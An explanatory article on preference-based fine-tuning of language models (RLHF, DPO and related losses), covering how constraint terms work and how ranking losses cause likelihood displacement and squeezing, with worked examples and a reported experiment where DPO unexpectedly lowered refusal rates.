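# Constraint terms in preference-based training of language models and their effect on capability

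## What does a preference-based objective optimise, and what is a constraint term?

Preference-based training of a language model follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually a round of supervised training on good answers. Each training example consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for which is better. The objective raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. OpenAI used a method of this kind to turn its GPT models into ChatGPT.

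Most preference-based objectives contain something besides the comparison, because training on rankings alone can damage a model. A constraint term is any part of the objective that limits how far training can change the model.

### How a model scores an answer

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these step probabilities, and its logarithm is their sum:

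$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\log p_1+\log p_2+\dots+\log p_{|y|}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$ (often called the policy), $p_1$ is the probability it gives the answer's first token, $p_2$ the probability it gives the second, and so on, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The total log-probability is never positive, and longer answers tend to have lower totals. Ten tokens with probability one half each add up to about −6.9, and twenty add up to about −13.9, although the model predicts each token equally well. Dividing by $|y|$ gives the per-token log-probability, which is about −0.69 in both cases.

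Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue in *SimPO* that an objective based on an answer's total log-probability forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long answers whenever the better answer is longer, so they use the average log-probability per token instead.

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to one. Training that makes one answer more probable therefore makes others less probable, and training that lowers the probability of two labelled answers shifts that probability to unlabelled ones.

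Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a given answer token by token. Its loss is the negative log-probability of that answer, $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, so minimising the loss raises the answer's probability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* that this is a weakness for reasoning tasks, where many routes lead to the right result. SFT concentrates probability on the one reference answer and treats every other answer as wrong, including correct ones. The quality of the reference answers also limits what imitation can achieve. Comparisons add information about which of two answers is better, which SFT lacks.

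### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for winner and loser). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe, in which the model writes two answers to each prompt after SFT and human labellers pick the one they prefer. Labels can also come from other sources. For some of their models, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt, scored them with a separate model, and kept the best and the worst. Wang and colleagues sorted worked solutions by whether the final answer was correct.

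Offline training uses a fixed set of such answers, while on-policy training uses answers generated by the current model as it changes.

To turn comparisons into something a model can optimise, most methods assume that a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ lies behind them. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general, links the two:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

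If two answers have equal rewards, the model predicts that labellers will prefer each one half the time. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, it predicts they will prefer that answer 73% of the time, and if the reward is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Fitting a reward model $r_\phi$ to a dataset means minimising $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both does not change it. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A loss that depends on how the scores of answers compare, and not on their absolute level, is called a ranking loss. The margin is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one.

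### The RLHF objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a teacher. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score, less a charge for moving away from where the model started:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

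The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood after SFT. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every answer, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on answers that were improbable under the reference model. It is an average over answers that the trained model writes, so estimating it requires sampling from that model. A value of 2 means that a typical answer from the trained model is about seven times as probable as it was under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much each unit of divergence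 lowers the objective.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, so its scores become unreliable if the language model drifts too far from them. Second, the penalty keeps the language model's answers varied, whereas maximising reward alone would reduce them to a few high-scoring ones.

The objective cannot be differentiated directly because answers are sampled as discrete tokens, so developers usually maximise it with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), subtracting $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each sampled answer. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) note in *RRHF* that some implementations keep $\beta$ fixed and others adjust it during training. They also note that PPO needs four models in memory at once: the model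 being trained, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how good an answer should be on average.

### From RLHF to DPO in four steps

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns the same objective into a loss on preference pairs, with no reward model and no sampling during training. *Lecture 6* of the online textbook *The RLHF Book* describes DPO as combining reward modelling and reinforcement learning into one supervised-style loss. Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss as follows.

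The RLHF objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, define the distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

Substituting it into the objective gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\|\pi^*]+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\theta$, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$. The best model is therefore the reference model with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

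Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with reward 0 and reference probability 0.6, and B with reward 1 and reference probability 0.4. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 64%. At $\beta=0.1$, where the penalty for diverging from the reference is weaker, it gives B more than 99.9%.

This solution is useless as a recipe, since the partition function $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. The second step turns the equation round and solves for the reward:

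$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward for an answer is therefore $\beta$ times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the optimal and reference models, plus an amount that is the same for all answers to the prompt. In the example at $\beta=1$, the log-ratios are 0.48 for B and −0.52 for A. Adding $\log Z=0.52$ to each gives the original rewards of 1 for B and 0 for A.

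Third comes substitution into the Bradley-Terry model, which needs the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and in the fourth step it cancels. In the example, the gap between the log-ratios is already 1, the true reward gap, without any knowledge of $Z$. Now put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and write $\rho=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for its log-ratio to the reference model, with subscripts $w$ and $l$ for the chosen and the rejected answer. Maximising the likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss:

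$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\rho_w-\beta\rho_l)\big]$$

The expression inside $\sigma$ is DPO's margin. The gradient pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, both weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. Training starts from the reference model, where every margin is zero and $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ is one half. At a margin of 3 it is about 0.05. It never reaches zero, so increasing the margin always lowers the loss a little.

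*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss, through the reference model. For any one pair, however, the reference model contributes only a constant to the margin. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) give mathematical reasons to doubt that this keeps a model near its starting point.

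### Eight objectives taken apart

Many methods are related to DPO, and their losses have more in common than their formulas suggest. To make the common structure easier to see, we add two abbreviations to the log-ratio $\rho$. Let $s=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the total log-probability of an answer and $\bar s=s/|y|$ its per-token average, again with subscripts $w$ and $l$ for the chosen and rejected answers. The table separates the part of each loss that compares answers from whatever constrains it. The formulas follow the comparison by Meng and colleagues, with corrections from the original papers, except that PRO's ranking part comes from Wang and colleagues.

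| Method | Ranking part (for KTO, the part that scores single answers) | What constrains it |
|---|---|---|
| RRHF (2023) | $\max(0,\ \bar s_l-\bar s_w)$ | Likelihood term on the best answer: $-s_w$ |
| SLiC-HF (2023) | $\max(0,\ \delta-s_w+s_l)$ | Likelihood term on a target answer: $-\lambda\, s_{\text{target}}$ |
| PRO (2023) | $-\sum_i\log\dfrac{\exp(\tau_i^{\max}\bar s_i)}{\exp(\tau_i^{\max}\bar s_i)+\sum_{j>i}\exp(\tau_i^{j}\bar s_j)}$ | Likelihood term: $\beta$ times the SFT loss on the top-ranked answer |
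| DPO (2023) | $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho_w-\beta\rho_l)$ | Reference model inside the log-ratios; no separate term |
| KTO (2024) | Chosen: $\lambda_w-\lambda_w\,\sigma(\beta\rho_w-z)$. Rejected: $\lambda_l-\lambda_l\,\sigma(z-\beta\rho_l)$ | Reference model inside the log-ratios and in the baseline $z$ |
| CPO (2024) | $-\log\sigma(\beta s_w-\beta s_l)$ | Likelihood term: $-\lambda\, s_w$ |
| ORPO (2024) | $-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\dfrac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\dfrac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$, with $p=e^{\bar s}$ | Likelihood term: $-\bar s_w$ |
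| SimPO (2024) | $-\log\sigma(\beta\bar s_w-\beta\bar s_l-\gamma)$ | None |

RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) and SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback) use a hinge loss, which is exactly zero once the chosen answer scores far enough above the rejected one. In RRHF any lead is enough, while SLiC-HF requires a lead of at least $\delta$. Yuan and colleagues add RRHF's likelihood term to the hinge without a weight, while the comparison by Meng and colleagues gives the likelihood term an adjustable weight. That comparison also simplifies SLiC-HF by applying the likelihood term to the chosen answer. The original *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies it either to the reference answer from the SFT data or to the best-ranked of several samples from the model.

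PRO (Preference Ranking Optimization) trains on whole rankings. It contrasts the best answer with all the others, then removes it and contrasts the second best with the rest, continuing down the ranking. The factors $\tau_i^j$ are gaps between the scores that a separate reward model assigns to answers $i$ and $j$, and $\tau_i^{\max}$ is the largest gap for answer $i$, so a much worse answer is penalised more heavily than a slightly worse one. With only two answers, the formula reduces to $-\log\sigma\big(\tau(\bar s_w-\bar s_l)\big)$, which is very similar to SimPO's. Wang and colleagues analyse only this ranking part. The full method in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds an SFT loss on the top-ranked answer to keep the model's replies fluent, with a weight of $0.05(n-1)^2$ for a ranking of $n$ answers.

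Unlike the other methods, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, named after the psychologists behind prospect theory) does not need pairs of answers. As *KTO* (2024) describes it, the method needs only a label on each answer, desirable or undesirable. It compares each answer's log-ratio with a baseline $z$, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the trained and the reference model. The loss therefore depends on the level of each score, which a ranking loss would ignore. The version in Meng and colleagues' comparison has a plus sign before the rejected term, which would train the model to write rejected answers. *MR-Align* (2025) gives the loss as a constant minus the value of the answer, which requires the minus sign in the table.

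*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced CPO for machine translation. CPO is DPO with a uniform distribution in place of the reference model, as *InPars+* (2025), a paper on search systems, explains. A uniform distribution assigns every answer the same probability, so it cancels out of the margin, and training doesn't need a second model in memory. Any constraint then comes from the likelihood term.

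ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also works without a reference model, but *ORPO* (2024) builds the method on the SFT phase itself. The likelihood term is therefore the main loss, and the ranking term is added to it with weight $\lambda$.

SimPO therefore has nothing in the last column. Its $\gamma$ increases the target margin rather than limiting the margin. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the loss has no KL regularisation, and they rely on a small learning rate, preference data from diverse domains and the robustness of large models to prevent forgetting. The size of $\beta$ also doesn't show how tightly a method constrains the model. They try values from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO, which uses totals over whole answers, and from 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, which uses averages per token.

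### Four kinds of constraint term

Constraint terms differ in what they limit. A penalty on the distance to a reference model covers the whole distribution of answers, including answers that appear nowhere in the training data. The KL penalty in RLHF works this way because the model keeps sampling new answers during training. DPO and KTO instead use the reference model in log-ratios on labelled answers. Yuan and colleagues leave a KL term out of RRHF, arguing that all its samples come from before training, so there is no changing sampler to restrain.

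A likelihood term instead works on particular answers. It adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer, or on another answer known to be good, and so constrains that answer's absolute probability, which a ranking loss leaves free. Papers also call it an SFT, NLL (negative log-likelihood) or retention term. Song and colleagues want it to keep the text fluent. Zhao and colleagues want it to keep the model close to its SFT version, and regard it as a substitute for a KL penalty, which would require keeping an extra copy of the weights. The term affects answers outside its target set only indirectly.

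Other methods cap the margin, or stop the scores of rejected answers from sinking too far. A hinge does the first in a weak sense, since it stops pushing once the margin is large enough. IPO (identity preference optimisation), a variant of DPO from 2023, is stricter. Its loss is

$$\left(\rho_w-\rho_l-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

which penalises a margin above the target as much as one below it. At $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, and a pair with a margin of 7 costs the same as a pair with a margin of 3. The loss still depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it limits how far they separate and leaves their common level open.

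Wang and colleagues propose two constraints on the scores of rejected solutions. Their detached constraint blocks the gradient through wrong solutions, so training raises the scores of correct solutions without explicitly lowering those of wrong ones. Their boundary constraint allows some lowering, but adds a term that pushes a wrong solution's score back up if it falls more than a set distance below that of the lowest-scoring correct solution. For example, if that distance is 0.15 and the lowest-scoring correct solution is at −0.50 per token, training pushes a wrong solution's score back up once it falls below −0.65.

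An explicit inequality states the limit as a condition that the trained model has to meet. Training then maximises an objective $J(\theta)$ subject to $C(\theta)\le\varepsilon$, where $C$ might be the KL divergence from the reference model or the SFT loss on chosen answers. The usual way to solve such a problem is to optimise

$$J(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(C(\theta)-\varepsilon\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

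and to update the multiplier $\lambda$ along with the model. It rises while the model violates the condition, and falls towards zero while the model satisfies it with room to spare. An ordinary penalty fixes the price of change and lets the amount of change come out as it may. An inequality fixes the permitted amount, and the price adjusts. RLHF with an adjustable $\beta$ comes close to this when the adjustment aims at a target divergence. None of the eight objectives in the table contains such a multiplier.

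### What the benchmarks test

The alignment tax is the capability a model loses through alignment training. Researchers usually measure it by running the same benchmarks before and after training.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests knowledge with four-option questions in 57 subjects, such as law, medicine and physics. The model only has to pick the right letter. GSM8K consists of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems, roughly 1,000 of them for testing. The model normally writes out its working, but the score counts only the final number, so a model that makes a single wrong step usually loses all credit for the problem.

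IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. HumanEval tests programming with 164 short Python tasks. For each task, the model receives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, then writes the rest. It completes a task if the code passes hidden tests.

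## Why can a loss that only ranks answers damage a model?

A ranking loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. This can happen even while the chosen answer's own probability drops, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops faster. The probability taken from both then goes to answers outside the training data, and whether the model gets worse depends on what those answers are.

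### The loss leaves the level of the probabilities open

The plain pairwise logistic loss, $-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$, depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen answer, $s_w$, and the rejected answer, $s_l$. The loss therefore stays the same if both answers become less probable by the same factor, whether ten or a million. The same is true of DPO's loss, where the reference model contributes only a constant. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination.

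Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: one chosen, one rejected and one that never appears in the training data. The table shows how their probabilities change from a starting point, which is also DPO's reference model. The last column gives the KL divergence from the start in nats (natural-logarithm units).

| State of the model | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | Pairwise logistic loss | DPO loss, $\beta=0.1$ | KL from the start |
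|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.470 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Both labelled answers ten times less probable | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.470 | 0.693 | 1.22 |
| Rejected answer falls further | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.949 | 0.020 | 0.537 | 1.36 |
| Alternative: unseen answer keeps its share | 0.7843 | 0.0157 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.537 | 0.31 |

In the second row, the model has moved 1.22 nats and gives the unseen answer 92% of the time, but neither loss has changed. In the third row, both losses have fallen, so the model has improved by the training objective, even though it now gives the unseen answer 95% of the time. The fourth row has the same loss as the third, but the model gives the chosen answer 78% of the time, which is what a developer would want.

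Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as one equation with two unknowns. They use soft labels, which set a finite target for the preference instead of an infinite one, so that the loss has an exact minimum. In their example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.01, and the loss is minimal whenever the chosen answer is 20 times as probable as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet this condition, as do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last number, which gives a ratio of only 5.) Both probabilities rise in the first case and fall in the second. They can't add up to more than one, which limits how far they can rise, but they can keep falling towards zero while the loss stays at its minimum.

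This doesn't show that training will reach the bad solution, but Guo and colleagues offer a reason to expect the probabilities of both labelled answers to drift downward. After pretraining and SFT, both answers are far more probable than a random string of words, and keeping them that probable depends on parameters that further training can disrupt. If the probabilities fall, nothing in the loss would restore them.

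They also show that DPO's loss, when taken over all possible pairs of answers, has the same gradient as a sum of two parts. One part raises or lowers each answer's probability according to how often labellers prefer it. The other compares the log-ratios of every pair and pulls them towards equality, which would hold the whole distribution near the reference model. In the second row of the table, the chosen and rejected answers have equal log-ratios, so this second part is zero for the labelled pair. It would be positive for any pair that included the unseen answer, but real datasets have no such pairs, so that information is missing from training.

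### Pushing down a rejected answer lowers good text too

Rejected answers usually come from a competent model or a human writer, and rank below the chosen answer because of one weak step of reasoning, a missing detail or their tone. Most of their tokens would be fine in a good answer.

Suppose two solutions to a word problem are identical until one correctly writes 15 and the other writes 14. The shared opening has the same probability in both, so it cancels out of the margin. After that number, the solutions continue with much the same words, and the model predicts those words from nearly identical internal states. An update that makes "so the total is" less probable after 14 will therefore also make it less probable after 15.

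*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in parameter space that raise each answer fastest. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, which changes the log-probabilities by amounts proportional to

$$\Delta s_w\propto\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle,\qquad \Delta s_l\propto\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2$$

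The margin grows by the difference, $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The chosen answer loses probability if $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. Then the inner product is 1.2, the chosen answer changes by −0.2 and the rejected answer by −2.8, and the margin still grows by 2.6. However similar the two gradients are, the chosen answer loses probability only if the rejected answer's gradient is longer, which may well be the case if the rejected answer has more tokens or less probable ones.

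Ren and Sutherland (2024) measured the spillover directly in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They had ChatGPT rephrase the chosen and rejected answers, then tracked the probability of the rephrasings during DPO without training on them. Rephrasings of rejected answers lost probability, as expected. Rephrasings of chosen answers also lost probability, more slowly than those of rejected answers but faster than the chosen answers themselves.

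Lowering the probability of rejected answers may still be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward push on preferred answers from its downward push on rejected ones and measures how each changes the model. On data like the training set, the upward push has most of the effect. On other data, the downward push begins to direct the model's changes later in training, which may be part of the reason DPO generalises better than SFT.

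### A logistic loss never stops asking for a larger margin

The chosen answer's log-probability cannot rise above zero, but the rejected answer's has no lower limit. If the loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens, most of the widening will eventually come from lowering the rejected answer's log-probability.

The logistic loss is of this kind, and in DPO its push fades slowly because the margin is $\beta$ times the gap between the log-ratios. At $\beta=0.1$, the push falls to a tenth of its initial strength only when the gap reaches 30, which gives a margin of 3. A gap of 30 means the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown by a factor of about ten trillion. In the third row of the table, the gap is only 3.4, so the push is still at 83% of its initial strength even though the model gives the unseen answer almost every time.

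The push from the loss weakens as the margin between the two answers grows. As Guo and colleagues point out, this weakening does not depend on how high or low the two probabilities are, so a pair whose probabilities have both fallen far receives almost no correction if the margin is wide.

A finite target for the margin doesn't remove the problem. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the probability of chosen answers falls similarly with IPO, which penalises a margin above its target. Pushing the margin up without limit makes the damage worse, but the damage can start without this if the loss doesn't fix the answers' individual probabilities and the chosen and rejected answers overlap.

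### Likelihood displacement and similar pairs

Razin and colleagues gave the name likelihood displacement, now the usual term, to cases where training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier papers had attributed the problem to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, answers of many tokens, or the SFT phase before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors. Their prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. They used OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, which are small open models from 2024.

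| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability, before and at its lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and No with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and Yes with a leading space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

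In Llama-3-8B, the probability of the preferred answer fell from 0.99 to 0.03, the largest drop in the table, but this did no harm because the probability went to other spellings of the same word. Training OLMo-1B to prefer No over Never, however, raised the probability of Yes. Base models without the SFT phase behaved the same way.

A language model computes a vector, the hidden embedding, from the text so far, and each token in the vocabulary has its own output vector. The dot product of the two is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the output vector of "No" minus that of "Never". The subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common, including their negative meaning.

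An example with two made-up features shows the effect. The first feature runs from denial to agreement and the second from emphatic to plain. No is at (−1, 1), Never at (−2, −1) and Yes at (1, 1), so No minus Never is (1, 2). Adding this difference to the hidden embedding raises the logit of No by 1 and that of Yes by 3, and lowers that of Never by 4. If No, Yes and Never start with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, they end at 0.42, 0.58 and 0.0002. No is now far more probable relative to Never, but Yes has become the most probable answer.

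### The CHES score

For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how similar two answers look to the model in question. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at each position of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall for the chosen answer. The derivation simplifies by treating hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely, describing only the instantaneous change, and setting a group of coefficients, which are mostly positive in practice, to one.

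The score nevertheless predicted displacement well in tests. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by CHES score, took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, the order of the subsets exactly matched the severity of displacement. Training on the highest-scoring pairs sharply lowered the chosen answers' log-probability, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. Two simpler measures, the similarity of the final hidden embeddings and the edit distance between the two texts, failed to predict displacement, although the developers of DPO-Positive had suspected that edit distance played a role.

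In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings of different answers were positive, so each extra token in the rejected answer tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues therefore filter data with a version of the score that divides by the answers' lengths, to avoid selecting pairs just by length.

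The most worrying result comes from an experiment in which researchers tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training mostly favoured one refusal over another, and probability moved from refusals to compliant answers.

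Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a likelihood term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised the rates less. The filter worked only when it kept no more than 15% of the data, so at least 85% of the pairs had to be discarded. Filtering also changes what the model learns, because pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer tend to have low scores, and these pairs are the clearest examples of the intended behaviour.

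*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still links displacement to pairs whose answers are too similar, now with newer models such as Qwen3 and Gemma-3. Chen and colleagues object to filtering out these pairs because even similar answers carry some information about which is better. They instead try small random changes to the model and favour those that make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, which avoids following the gradient of a margin loss on these pairs.

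### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland tracked many kinds of answer during DPO, including rephrasings, answers to other questions and random sentences, and found that none gained probability. Because probabilities sum to one, some outputs they did not track must have become more likely.

Their explanation starts with softmax. Lowering a token's log-probability by gradient descent reduces its logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and a step of size 1 lowers the log-probability of the last. The first three logits rise by 0.60, 0.20 and 0.15, and the last falls by 0.95. The new probabilities are 0.71, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.01. The most probable token gains 0.11, but the rejected token loses only 0.04. The rest comes from the two middle tokens, which the loss did not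 target.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that the most probable of the other tokens must gain probability. The effect is stronger when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, as pretrained models do, and when the rejected token was improbable to begin with. Offline data often contain improbable tokens because another model or a human wrote the answers.

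To test this in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models, on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. At every position in a chosen answer, they recorded the model's most probable next token, given the chosen text up to that point. Over eight epochs of DPO, the total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen answers from −130 to −90. DPO had made the model's top tokens much more probable, whether or not they belonged to a good answer. They suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

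They also tried running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. If squeezing is worst for improbable answers, making the rejected answers more probable first should weaken it. Other answers did lose probability more slowly during DPO. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT, as judge, preferred the resulting model to one trained the usual way in 69% of comparisons, and Claude 3 did so in 60%. Before DPO, both judges had slightly favoured the model trained the usual way. This is good evidence that the probability of rejected answers matters, at least for models of this size and for fairly long training.

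Later papers extend this account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that take images as well as text. It traces squeezing to "easy negatives", which are rejected answers that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the push against the rejected answer can remain large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the push against rejected answers makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. It treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as one effect.

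### Where the two accounts disagree

Ren and Sutherland write that their conclusions align well with those of Razin and colleagues. But Razin and colleagues prove that likelihood displacement can't happen in the simple setting where Ren and Sutherland derive squeezing, which has single-token answers and a fixed hidden embedding.

The four tokens above show why. Suppose the second token, with probability 0.20, is the chosen one. Raising its probability lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability, which exactly cancels the rise from pushing down the rejected token. The only remaining changes are +1 to the chosen token's logit and −1 to the rejected token's. The probabilities become 0.46, 0.41, 0.11 and 0.01, so the chosen token's probability has doubled and the most likely token's has fallen.

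The cancellation depends on both pushes acting on the same prediction. In answers of many tokens, this stops once the two answers differ, because the model then predicts each answer's next token from a different text. Squeezing can then occur along the rejected answer with nothing to offset it. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the two pushes interact in more complicated ways in real answers than in their derivation, and their measurements come from real answers. The proof therefore shows that squeezing alone doesn't explain displacement, but not how much squeezing contributes in practice.

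The two accounts also disagree on a more practical question, which is what makes a pair of answers dangerous. Ren and Sutherland attribute the risk to rejected answers that the model would hardly ever write. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why on-policy variants of DPO often do better, since a model's own samples are seldom improbable. Razin and colleagues attribute the risk to pairs whose two answers the model represents in similar ways. Their refusal experiment separates the two explanations. Each model had written both answers itself before training, so the squeezing that Ren and Sutherland describe should have been mild, but refusals still collapsed. Similarity is therefore the better explanation for pairs the model wrote itself, though both may apply to offline data from other writers.

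DPO does not always cause displacement. In the CHES experiment, chosen answers gained probability on the low-scoring subsets. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument that DPO inevitably makes the chosen answer less probable, because the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the reference model equals minus a KL divergence and so can't be positive. But that average covers everything the reference model might write. It implies that the chosen answers become less probable only if they are distributed like the reference model's own output, which is roughly true when SFT has fitted the model closely to those same answers. Pipano and colleagues look for the cause of displacement in the divergence that the objective uses, and give a condition on it that is necessary for resisting displacement.

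### When displacement is harmless

A fall in the chosen answer's log-probability is a poor measure of damage. The chosen answer may be only the better of two mediocre ones, and a model that shifts probability from it to a better answer has improved. Long answers also have many near-equivalents, and it makes little difference which one the model favours. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success at general instruction-following that this displacement is often harmless there.

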